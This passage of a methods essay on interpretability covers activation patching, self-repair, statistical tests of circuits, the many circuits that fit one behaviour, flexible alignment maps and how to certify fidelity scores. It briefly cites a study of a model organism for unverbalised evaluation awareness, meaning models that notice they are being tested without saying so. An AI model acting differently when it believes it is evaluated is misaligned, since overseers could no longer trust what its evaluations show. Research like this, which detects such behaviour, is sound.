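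They also object to the experiments. GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the indirect-object prompts right, so in their view a patch that flips 4.2% of answers is not evidence of relevant structure. The share of the right name's lead that a patch removes can be large even when the output barely changes. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, for example, the patch counts as removing about 50% of the lead. In another experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so DAS may learn only to return the second fact's answer.

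The criticism of the fact experiment seems right, and the toy example shows that the decomposition test is unreliable on its own. The objection to the 4.2% is weaker, because several parts of a circuit often contribute to one signal, so a part could matter without flipping many answers by itself. Both sides agree that this MLP carries little or no position information, but a researcher who had only the 46.7% could conclude otherwise.

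The comparison with the whole activation doesn't depend on how anyone decomposes the direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to first order, the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole. If patching the direction DAS found in the MLP removes 46.7% of the lead, but patching the whole activation increases the lead by 8%, then patching the rest of the activation must increase it by roughly 55%. The rest of the activation therefore nearly cancels the effect of the direction DAS found.

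They trace most of this kind of excess to the training objective. Standard DAS rewards a larger effect even after the patch has changed the output as much as changing the entire input would. On film reviews, it found a direction in the last state before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B that had three times the effect of changing the input. When they instead trained it to match the effect of changing the input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. By this standard, even the residual-stream direction in the table is somewhat inflated, at 140.7% against 123.6%, though the whole activation there also has a large effect. Anyone who trains a direction to turn "Paris" into "Rome" should therefore report the whole-activation patch from the same place and test the direction on countries not used in training.

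### When ablating a busy part changes little

Ablation can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making an important part look unimportant. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the researcher replaces the layer's output and lets later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer should also disrupt whatever depends on it.

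Later layers were compensating for the ablation. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed far more. Late MLP layers, which usually lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. This compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer with a direct effect of 2 would show a total effect of only about 0.6. Wang and colleagues had seen similar backup heads in GPT-2 small and suspected that they came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches units off, but this model was trained without dropout.

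Rushing and Nanda found the same pattern for single heads, on ordinary text and in several model families. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they call the other 0.3 self-repair. Self-repair varied so much from token to token that no fixed correction would work, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from the rescaling step alone.

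The two kinds of response support different conclusions. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit for "Paris", but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.3. A backup head that was previously inactive may now add 0.7. In that case, the ablated head did supply the full 1.0 on the ordinary run, and the ablation understates its role. Alternatively, an MLP may normally subtract 0.7 in response to the head and stop once the head is gone. In that case, the head's net contribution was 0.3, which the ablation measures correctly. A researcher can distinguish these cases by recording what each later layer contributes before and after the ablation, as McGrath and colleagues did.

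This kind of subtraction may be common on ordinary runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, adjacent layers tend to write partly opposing vectors, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. GPT-2 did not show this pattern. They measured whole vectors, so the results don't show how much of a particular answer's logit one layer adds and the next removes.

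For the champagne prompt, if ablating the part that seems to carry France causes only a small drop, that part may still have contributed to the answer. To find out, the researcher would also need to measure its direct contribution, if it has one, and ablate it together with any likely backups. Wang and colleagues identified the backup heads this way, by ablating the Name Movers first.

### The blind spot of patching one site at a time

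Even a complete set of single patches leaves some combinations of activations untested. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work out what this can hide. Take two parts, A and B, where A feeds B, and describe their outputs by single numbers a and b. Suppose that b normally equals a, that both are 0 on the clean run, and that there are two hypotheses about the score:

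f = a + b

g = a + b + a(b − a)

| Intervention | a | b | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A to 1 and let B recompute | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Set B to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 1 and hold B at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Patching only A leaves b equal to a, so b − a is 0. Patching only B leaves a at 0. The extra term in g is 0 in both cases, whatever the patched values, so single patches can't distinguish the hypotheses. But their predictions differ when A changes and B doesn't.

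The problem gets worse with more parts. Kadu and colleagues consider all hypotheses that are polynomials of degree at most 3, with straight-line connections between the parts. For two parts, such a polynomial has 10 free coefficients, and single patches can fix at most 7 independent combinations of them, leaving 30% undetermined. For five parts, it has 56 coefficients, and single patches can fix at most 16 combinations, leaving 71.4% undetermined.

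Connections in trained models are not exactly linear, so how much single patching misses is a matter of degree. The team recorded 185 runs on pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In every run, single patching was at least slightly sensitive to every cubic hypothesis. The team then used only the activations to estimate which interaction single patching should be least able to detect, the counterpart of a(b − a), and calculated how much that interaction would change the score. In 171 of the 185 runs, the mean square of this change was more than ten times larger when they patched both layers at once than when they patched one at a time, which makes its typical size more than about three times larger. In 180 runs, the advantage of patching both layers was greater for this interaction than for 95% of randomly chosen ones.

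These figures describe how visible an interaction would be if the model had one, but they don't show that it does. The runs also share prompts and tasks, and Kadu and colleagues chose this analysis after inspecting the data.

### Testing whether an effect carries over

To find out whether two parts interact, one can run the missing combinations. Let Y(u, v) be the score with A's output set to u and B's to v, and write 0 for the clean output of each. The measure is

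T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

If T is 0, changing B has the same effect whether or not A has changed. In the example above, with u and v both 1, T is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for f and 2 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 1 for g.

Kadu and colleagues applied this to the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, with S-Inhibition heads as A and Name Movers as B. In the median run, changing the S-Inhibition head altered the Name Mover's effect by a root-mean-square average of 2.62% of its typical size over 256 combinations. The largest deviation in each run was much higher, with a median of 17.4%. Fitting a cubic polynomial to the single patches did not predict T well enough to replace running the combinations. Its typical error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for always predicting 0.

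They next fixed two criteria for a small interaction and collected 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates. All eight templates met both criteria, but the criteria were fairly lenient. One allowed an interaction of up to 0.10 logits, more than ten times the median in the first experiment. The other allowed up to 1% of the full range of the Name Mover's effect, and the templates' interactions were between 0.52% and 0.88% of that range. In the first experiment, the median ratio of that range to the typical effect was 6.47. If the same ratio holds for the new prompts, their interactions were about 3–6% of the typical effect, which is still small but larger than the headline figure.

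The comparison with control heads, which have no claimed role in the task, was inconclusive because most of their interactions were too small to distinguish clearly from numerical noise. Only 111 of 268 control runs exceeded ten times the noise level, compared with all 281 runs on the circuit's heads. The plan required every criterion to pass, so Kadu and colleagues treat the whole result as exploratory. Two of their other registered hypotheses failed. The exploratory result covers one small model, twelve pairs of heads and one grid of replacement values.

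The small interaction doesn't conflict with the large ones that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured, because those are between a head and everything else in the model. The experiment also didn't test the route that Wang and colleagues proposed, in which S-Inhibition heads change what the Name Movers write, because it set the Name Mover's output by hand. The same limit would apply to the champagne prompt if A were the part that represents France and B the part that writes "Paris". A T close to 0 would show that their contributions to the score add up, but not whether B takes France as its input. To test that, the researcher would have to replace France with Italy at A, let B recompute, and record whether it now writes "Rome".

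## Testing a whole circuit and its rivals

Patching one or two parts at a time shows what those parts contribute. Someone who names a circuit makes the larger claim that its connections carry out the task and the rest of the model doesn't. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned that claim into hypotheses that researchers can reject with data.

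They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers and whose edges carry one node's output to another. To run a circuit on its own, they keep the signals on its edges and replace those on every other edge with zeros or with values from an altered prompt. To knock the circuit out, they do the reverse. A score s measures performance on each prompt. For the champagne prompt, s could be the Paris-minus-Rome logit difference.

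### Three tests in which the ideal circuit is the null

An ideal circuit would have three properties, each with its own test: it would perform as well as the full model, removing it would leave nothing relevant behind, and it would contain no unnecessary edges.

The equivalence test compares the circuit with the model, prompt by prompt. Let Δ be the circuit's score minus the model's. The null hypothesis is

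H₀: |P(Δ > 0) − 1/2| < ε

With ε = 0.1, the circuit should beat the model on between 40% and 60% of prompts. The statistic is the distance between the observed share of wins and 1/2. The reference distribution is the binomial distribution of the number of wins when the true rate is 60%, the edge of the allowed range.

In the independence test, the researcher knocks out the circuit and scores the rest of the model on a set of prompts. The null hypothesis is that these scores are independent of the full model's scores on the same prompts. The test statistic is the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, which detects nonlinear as well as linear relationships. To get a reference distribution, the researcher shuffles the full model's scores among the prompts many times and recomputes the statistic. Passing is necessary for an ideal circuit but not sufficient, because a circuit would also pass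 if the rest of the model solved every prompt by the same margin.

The minimality test asks how much each edge e matters:

δ(e) = average of |s(circuit) − s(circuit without e)|

The next step is to estimate how large δ would be for an edge that does nothing. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges, and record the change. Repeating this 1,000 to 10,000 times gives the reference distribution. The null hypothesis is that the real edge matters more than at least 90% of the added ones. If the test rejects this for any edge after a Bonferroni correction, the circuit contains an unnecessary edge.

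In all three tests the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes when the data fail to reject that hypothesis. The caption of the results table has this backwards. Passing is weak support, because a small experiment can fail to reject almost any hypothesis. Suppose a circuit beats the model on only 30% of prompts. It passes the equivalence test with 6 wins out of 20 (p = 0.26) but fails with 60 wins out of 200 (p is about 0.002), even though it is equally bad in both cases. When regulators test generic drugs, the null hypothesis is instead that the two drugs differ, and the manufacturer needs enough data to reject it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often bad circuits pass their equivalence and independence tests.

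### Two tests against random circuits

The other two tests put the burden of proof on the circuit. In the sufficiency test, the null hypothesis is

H₀: P(the circuit is closer to the model than a random circuit is) ≤ 0.9

where closeness depends on the average gap between the circuit's scores and the model's. The researchers build random circuits by taking random walks through the graph from input to output until they have enough edges. The statistic is the share of random circuits that the candidate beats, and the reference distribution is binomial with a success rate of 0.9. With 100 random circuits and a 5% significance level, the candidate has to beat at least 96.

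The partial necessity test does the same for knockouts. Its null hypothesis is that removing the candidate does more damage than removing a random circuit at most 90% of the time. The difficulty of both tests depends on the size of the random circuits. Almost any sensible candidate will beat a random 5% of the model's edges, but a random 90% probably includes most of the candidate.

### How six circuits fared

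Two of the six circuits came from Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a transformer's weights, so the true circuits are known. One reverses a sequence and the other computes the proportion of x's so far. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models: an induction circuit in a two-layer transformer, the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, a "greater-than" circuit in the same model, and a circuit that predicts the next variable name in a Python docstring. The greater-than circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

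| Circuit | Share of prompts on which it beat the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Always tied | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits pass the equivalence test by design. They always tie with the model and never beat it, so the formula, applied literally, would fail a perfect copy. The docstring circuit's pass on minimality is also doubtful, because Shi and colleagues report in an appendix that fewer than half of its edges stood out from the added ones.

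The induction circuit did best of the four, passing two of three tests, but its pass on minimality is more informative than its pass on independence. With 1,000 added edges for comparison, the minimality test would almost certainly have detected an edge that outdid only 80% of them. The independence test gave a p-value of 0.669 on 40 passages, which could mean either that nothing relevant remains outside the circuit or that the test couldn't detect what does.

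The discovered circuits did much better when compared with random circuits. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits matched the model more closely than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the other two beat random circuits with 30%. Knocking out any of the four did more damage than knocking out random edges from elsewhere in the model. But for the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, knocking out the circuit did more damage than knocking out the whole model. This happened only when the replacement values came from altered prompts, not when they were zeros, so a knockout score may partly reflect the choice of replacement. Removing about half the edges in the greater-than circuit, or about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, had little effect on how well the circuit matched the model. Shi and colleagues conclude that these circuits are far from random but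 fall short of the ideal, which seems right.

### Many circuits can pass

A circuit can outperform 100 random circuits and still do no better than some untested rival. There are so many possible circuits that a random sample is unlikely to include a good alternative. The only way to be sure of finding every alternative is to enumerate them all, which is feasible only in a very small network.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit as its own network, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to assign each unit a logic gate that fit its activations. A circuit might compute "A or B, but not both", for example, or "A without B, or B without A". The circuits had about 536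 consistent labellings each on average, giving over 45,000 explanations of the same simple behaviour.

They also chose an algorithm first and then searched for units that could implement it. They judged each match by its interchange intervention accuracy. To measure this, the researcher replaces a variable's value with its value on another input, in both the algorithm and the network, and counts how often the outputs agree. They tried only two algorithms, and both could be placed in the network with perfect accuracy, in 159 ways altogether.

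The count of 85 probably overstates the disagreement, because adding a nearly idle unit to a perfect circuit can produce another perfect circuit, but this doesn't explain why two different algorithms both fit. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though only up to four gates. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

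Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a large transformer, but there are related results for larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, a discovery algorithm returned circuits with different structures but interchangeable functions when the inputs were varied. By contrast, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits from different variants of the same task often shared few edges and reproduced the model's behaviour poorly on each other's variants, which suggests that the model uses different mechanisms for different examples.

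Running each circuit on the other's prompts helps show whether the two circuits describe the same process or different ones. If a circuit found on wine prompts also works on spirits prompts, and the spirits circuit works on wine prompts, they probably describe the same process. If neither transfers, averaging them into a single "drinks" circuit would hide a real difference.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) measured the problem directly in pretrained models from three families by testing every subset of the groups of neurons under study. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Whether a circuit is unique may therefore depend on the prompt.

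Having several valid explanations needn't be a problem for someone who only wants to predict or control a model. Méloux and colleagues point to physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics assume different entities but make identical predictions. The two-step and association accounts, however, make different predictions about what happens when someone changes France, so accepting both would mean giving up on finding out which is right.

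### How a flexible map can fit any algorithm

To claim that a network implements an algorithm, a researcher has to specify an alignment map, which states which activations represent which of the algorithm's variables. A flexible enough map can itself compute the step that the researcher is looking for in the network.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give an example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. The task is to take four binary inputs and say whether the first pair matches if and only if the second pair does. A step-by-step algorithm computes B₁ (whether the first pair matches) and B₂ (whether the second pair matches), then outputs 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. A direct algorithm computes D₁, which is the same as B₁, and D₂, which is the final answer computed from all four inputs, then outputs D₂. No later step uses D₁, so changing it alone never affects the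 output.

We can now define B₂ as "D₁ equals D₂". This always gives the right value for the second pair, and under this description the direct algorithm behaves exactly like the step-by-step one, even under intervention. For example, D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0 for the inputs 1, 1, 1, 0, so B₁ is 1, B₂ is 0 and the output is 0. If we set B₁ to 0 and hold B₂ at 0, D₁ becomes 0, and D₂ must change to 1 to keep B₂ at 0. The output becomes 1, as it would in the step-by-step algorithm. The supposed edit to an intermediate step has also rewritten the answer, which is the same concern as the overlap between France and Paris.

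Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much more general result. Under five assumptions, some alignment map will fit any given algorithm to any given network perfectly:

- there are countably many possible inputs
- every layer gives each input its own activation
- every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output
- the network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order
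- the network solves the task

Roughly, if each input produces a different activation, a map can identify the input from its activation, compute the value of the algorithm's variable, and store that value in a coordinate that the map itself creates. After a swap, the map returns whichever activation produces the required output.

Their experiments also covered networks that can't do the task, which the proof did not. They used a small neural network as the map to align an algorithm for the indirect-object task with randomly initialised Pythia models, and got perfect interchange accuracy. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around step 3,000, but their most flexible map had nearly perfect accuracy from the start of training. A linear map, the type that distributed alignment search uses, came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

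Because of that difference, the usual reply is to restrict the maps. A linear map could not have rescued the direct algorithm above, because "D₁ equals D₂" is not a linear function. But Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. There is good evidence that networks represent some concepts nonlinearly, and a linear map would miss those. Linear maps are also sometimes more accurate than the model, so they may have learned a little of the task. Restricting the map to linear functions also doesn't solve the problem with France and Paris, whose vectors can overlap linearly.

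A better restriction is to test the map on values that weren't in its training data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map's accuracy fell to a low level. It had learned what to do with particular names, and the existence proof guarantees nothing more. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach questions about which maps to allow.

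Restricting the maps helps when too many explanations fit the same data. When several mechanisms in the model can each produce the answer on their own, Méloux and colleagues recommend asking richer questions, mainly through more targeted interventions. In the example with D₁ and D₂, changing D₁ while holding D₂ fixed is decisive because the output stays the same. The equivalent for the champagne prompt is to replace France with Italy while holding the Paris component of the same activation at its normal value.

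### Checking as you go

After choosing a map and an intervention, a researcher has to estimate the score from a limited number of runs. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives a method for doing this when the researcher looks at the results as they come in. The method requires a score Y between 0 and 1, a stated distribution of prompts, and a stated distribution of interventions. It estimates θ, the average of Y over both distributions.

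If the researcher fixes the number of runs n in advance, a standard interval for θ is the observed average plus or minus

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the chance that the interval misses θ. With δ = 0.05 and 2,000 runs, this comes to 0.030. But people rarely work this way. They do 100 swaps, look at the interval, do 100 more, and stop when the lower end clears 0.90. The 5% applies to a single look at a preset n, and every further look is another chance to be wrong. Someone who kept looking indefinitely would be practically certain to see the interval miss θ at some point, and stopping at a favourable moment makes it likelier that the reported interval is one of the misses.

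An anytime-valid interval covers every look at once. The simplest version gives the nth run its own error allowance,

δ_n = 6δ / (π²n²)

and uses it in place of δ. These allowances add up to δ over all n, so the chance of ever missing θ is at most 5%, whenever the researcher stops. The price is width: at 2,000 runs, the margin is 0.070 instead of 0.030.

A second version recovers most of this by treating the data as a series of bets. For each candidate value m of the average, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m:

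K_n(m) = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λ_n(Y_n − m))

The stakes λ can depend only on earlier results. If m is the true average, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever turning 1 unit into 20. The interval therefore excludes any m against which the gambler has reached 20. When scores vary little, the gambler reaches 20 quickly against wrong values of m, and the interval is narrow.

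Searching for counterexamples causes a different error, because it changes which cases go into the average. Suppose 10% of the prompts in the stated distribution are about wine, and an explanation fails on half of those and never elsewhere, so its failure rate is 5%. A researcher who notices the pattern and makes half the tests about wine will measure a failure rate of 25%. The researcher can correct this by weighting each test by its probability under the stated distribution divided by its probability in the researcher's sampling. Wine prompts then count 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 each and the others 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, which brings the estimate back to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 5%. Asiaee always includes some ordinary sampling in the search, which keeps the weights from becoming very large.

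### What the certified scores showed

Asiaee tested five indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small, each with 3 to 13 heads. The score was the share of the normal logit difference that returned when Asiaee copied the circuit's clean activations into a run on an altered prompt. Each circuit's average score was between 0.959 and 0.972. After 2,000 runs, the betting interval had a margin of about 0.005. Certifying that the 13-head circuit recovers at least 0.90 of the difference took 102 runs with the betting interval and 1,875 with the simpler one.

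Another experiment compared a network that classifies handwritten digits with simplified versions of it. One version kept the 256 units, out of 512 in a layer, whose activations varied most. With a fixed probability, Asiaee replaced each remaining unit's value with its value on another image, then checked whether the full and simplified networks still agreed. At a probability of 0.1, they agreed 99% of the time, and the betting interval certified at least 90% agreement in 64 runs. At 0.5, they agreed 69% of the time, and none of the 12 simplified networks reached 90%. A fidelity score therefore means little unless the author reports how severe the interventions were.

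Asiaee stress-tested the intervals in 500 simulated evaluations by checking the result after every ten samples and stopping as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. The 95% betting interval still contained the true value 96.6% of the time. The case for adaptive sampling is weaker. In a small comparison with five repetitions, the best adaptive sampler needed a median of 118 runs to show that a poor explanation was poor, while ordinary random sampling needed 88.

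All five GPT-2 circuits eventually certified at 0.95, including the one with only three heads, so certification gives no reason to prefer one of them as the mechanism. Asiaee says that the method solves the problem of estimating a quantity but leaves open whether the explanation captures the model's causal structure. Under the permissive description, for instance, the direct algorithm from Geiger and colleagues' example would agree with the step-by-step algorithm on every run. In the digit experiment, an explanation with perfect agreement certified at 0.95 after 125 runs. The direct algorithm would certify just as fast, although nothing in it reads D₁.

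## When a result is a stress test and when it is a confirmation

Transformer researchers have no agreed rule for when a result confirms a claim about a mechanism, and some use "confirm" for any result that fits the claim. Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, trained small models to tell two distributions apart and found that the models' outputs correlated only weakly with those of a simple averaging method. They describe this as "confirming that the model is not merely averaging labels", although they later call their evidence about the models' internals correlational.

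Other researchers have defined their own categories. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) counts a prediction as frozen only if the researchers computed it before scoring any new model against the others, and presents exploratory and post hoc results as descriptions. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) marks each registered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable, where "unscoreable" means that the instrument or the intervention failed a validity check. Kadu and colleagues use seven labels for their claims, among them "proved", "post hoc" and "replicated". These schemes mostly depend on whether the researchers made their choices before seeing the data, and whether the test could have counted against their claims.

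### Choosing before looking

Exploratory research looks for patterns and suggests hypotheses, while confirmatory research tests hypotheses stated in advance. Psychologists learned to separate the two after a 2015 project repeated a large set of published studies. Statistically significant results appeared in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the repeats. One remedy was preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data.

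Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that preregistration is needed more when the subjects are language models, because another run takes seconds and costs pennies, while the number of defensible choices stays very large. To illustrate this, Vaccaro tested for anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull later estimates towards it, in 2,430 ways. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong reverse anchoring. A researcher could have picked a few that agreed across three model families and reported a finding that looked robust.

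Vaccaro writes about behaviour, but lens experiments are just as quick to run and also leave the researcher many choices. The prompts that someone used to search for "France" can't also test whether France is a step. Researchers who use Vaccaro's template therefore report their pilot history as well as their final plan. A researcher who tried fifteen prompts before choosing one has done nothing wrong, but may have chosen it because it gave the expected answer.

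### Whether the test could have failed

Fixing a prediction in advance is not enough if it would have come true even if the claim were false. In the philosopher Mayo's (2018) theory of evidence, data support a claim only if the claim agrees with them and would probably not have agreed so well if it were false. Mayo calls agreement "bad evidence, no test" when the method was practically guaranteed to find it. One of Mayo's examples is a Duke University model meant to predict which cancer treatment would suit a patient. According to a student who raised concerns, the developers had removed over half of the samples and kept those the model fitted best. When outsiders kept the training and test data separate, the model did no better than chance.

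In an invented example based on the champagne question, a researcher predicts that swapping one country for another in the middle layers will produce the new country's capital on at least 30 of 50 new prompts. If the two-step account is right and each swap independently has a 70% chance of working, the prediction comes true about 95% of the time. If a rival account is right and each swap independently has a 40% chance of working, it comes true about 0.3% of the time, so 30 or more successes would be strong evidence against that rival.

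But on the simplest association account, swapping countries is much the same edit as swapping capitals, so swaps could also work 70% of the time even if the model had no France step. Using more prompts or a stricter threshold would not help distinguish these two explanations.

The researcher could add a second prediction, that swapping the capitals in the same layers will work on at most 10 of the 50 prompts. If the two swaps push the activation equally far in the same direction, they succeed and fail on the same prompts, so the two predictions can't both hold under the association account, whatever the success rate.

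Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, criticises the ratio of probabilities used in the odds rule on two grounds. The ratio is the same whether the researcher thought of the hypothesis beforehand or built it to fit the data. It also compares a claim with only one rival at a time. A single white swan refutes "all swans are black", so the ratio infinitely favours "90% of swans are white" over that rival, but one swan hardly tests the 90% figure. Similarly, an experiment that rules out the association account may do nothing to rule out memorisation.

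A Bayesian can answer part of this by including the search in the calculation. If a researcher searches thousands of readings and will report "France" wherever it appears, such a report is likely under almost any account, so the likelihood ratio falls towards 1. The calculation is only possible if the researcher discloses the search, so both schools need the same record of what was tried.

*Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* raises a harder objection, that judging how severe a test was requires knowing all the alternative hypotheses in advance. Nobody can list every way a transformer might arrive at "Paris". In practice, a researcher can limit the conclusion by naming the alternatives that the test would probably have exposed and claiming nothing about the rest.

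### Five conditions for a confirmation

With these ideas, a result deserves to be called a confirmation of a mechanistic claim if it meets five conditions:

1. The researcher fixed the prediction and the threshold beforehand. "France will show up in the middle layers" is too loose to fail, while "at least 30 of 50 swaps will succeed at layers 15 to 25" is not.
2. The measure bears directly on the claimed mechanism. A claim that later layers use France needs an intervention, since the logit lens, as Barez and colleagues point out, doesn't test what its words do in the computation.
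3. The test includes a control that the named rivals would fail, such as the swap of capitals.
4. The data are fresh. For a pretrained model this means new prompts, preferably about countries that played no part in the exploration. *Natural Ungrokking* could go further because it trained its own models: it set aside three random seeds, trained models from them, and left those models unexamined for a later replication.
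5. The researcher states the scope, meaning the model, the kind of prompt and the rivals that the test could have exposed.

A result that lacks any of these is descriptive, however large the effect. Descriptive results can still be informative, and an unregistered swap experiment can shift the odds much further than a registered test of something everyone already believed. The label means only that the researcher may have been able to adjust the test to fit the result, or that the experiment did not test the mechanism.

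In a descriptive stress test, researchers apply a proxy to a new model or setting and check whether it behaves as a hypothesis predicts. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, shows "spiders" as the J-lens's top word when a Qwen model answers the question about the animal that spins webs. *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, reports successful readouts in all six cases on a model with 0.8 billion parameters, and rightly describes this as a partial reproduction that supports no claim about Claude. Neither demonstration includes a swap, but both can help researchers choose open models to try one on.

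Failed stress tests can be more useful than passed ones because they show where a method stops working, as happened when people tried the logit lens on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. How much a failure should lower confidence depends on how general the claim was. A clear failure in one transformer refutes the claim that a method works in every transformer, but it may be only weak evidence against a claim restricted to large models.

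### What a blank reading is worth

When a proxy finds nothing, either the mechanism is absent or the proxy missed it. Mayo gives an everyday example of how to tell. Before a trip, Mayo steps on three scales, with and without three one-pound books, and all three register the extra weight. If all three later show a four-pound gain, it would be absurd to suppose that they work for books and fail only for people. If they showed no gain, that would be good evidence that there was none, because they have already been shown to detect added weight.

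Interpretability methods can be tested on a model whose mechanism someone built in, like the compiled transformers that Shi and colleagues used. Sharkey and colleagues mention another way to make such a model, using training that enforces a chosen explanation. Compiled models have unnatural weights. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) explains that the InterpBench benchmark avoids this problem by training a second transformer to match the compiled circuit under interventions, while penalising any contribution from parts outside it. The resulting model has the known circuit but weights much like those of an ordinary model.

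*MIB* (2025), another benchmark, used the same method to train a six-layer model with a simplified indirect-object circuit. Researchers know the model's true connections, so they can compute a discovery method's precision (the share of returned connections that are real) and recall (the share of real connections that are returned).

Researchers can know the right answer to a task, and even the right intermediate steps, without knowing the mechanism a model uses. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, trained transformers to follow a chain of arrows between numbered nodes, so that every intermediate node was known. In a model that applies one block of four layers eight times, probes found the nodes one after another, and patching indicated that the model used them. An ordinary 32-layer model also learned the task when trained at a lower learning rate. On four-step chains,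 probes could not decode its intermediate nodes in the first 25 layers, and then all of them and the answer became decodable between layers 26 and 30. Although the task and its correct steps are the same for both models, a probe halfway through would find intermediate nodes in the first model but not in the second. Chaudhry and Gadkari's task likewise has a known best decision rule, but they did not build in a circuit for computing it.

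Whether a proxy's accuracy is known affects the meaning of both kinds of result:

| Proxy result | Accuracy known from models with a known mechanism | Accuracy unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Evidence for the mechanism, if the proxy rarely gives false alarms | A lead worth following with an intervention; rivals may produce the same reading |
| Negative | Evidence against the mechanism, if the proxy usually detects it | Very little evidence either way |

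Suppose that in built models a lens detects a country step 90% of the time when there is one, and gives a false alarm 20% of the time when there isn't. Starting from even odds, a positive reading raises the probability of the step to 82%, and a blank one lowers it to 11%. If the lens detects only 30% of real steps, with the same rate of false alarms, a blank reading lowers the probability only to 47%. The researcher has calibrated the lens in both cases, but a blank reading is substantial evidence against the step only in the first.

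Establishing a high detection rate takes a fair number of built models. If a lens succeeds on all n of them, the lower 95% limit on its true detection rate is 0.05^(1/n), which is 74% for ten models and 90% for thirty. This assumes that the models are a random sample of the kind that matters.

Calibration on a purpose-built model may not carry over to the model under study. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that how readable a purpose-built model is depends strongly on how its makers trained it. Accuracy also varies with the prompts. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, the better of two J-lens word lists had an AUC of 0.821 on one benchmark and 0.516 on another. AUC is the chance that a random case with the target behaviour scores above a random case without it, so 0.5 is guessing. A researcher could therefore conclude almost nothing from a low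 score on prompts like those in the second benchmark. Calibration should use several models, built in different ways, and prompts like those in the real study.

### The J-lens on GPT-2

An independent researcher fitted a J-lens to GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and compared it with the logit lens on 60 prompts. Each lens was scored by how highly it ranked the model's top next-token prediction. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers. In the early layers its median rank was in the thousands, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43. Fitting the J-lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 changed little. On GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), the J-lens did better at one of 23 layers, by a single rank.

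A coding error is an unlikely explanation. With the identity matrix in place of the Jacobian, the code reproduced the logit lens exactly, as the formula requires. The derivatives also matched direct measurements on the network.

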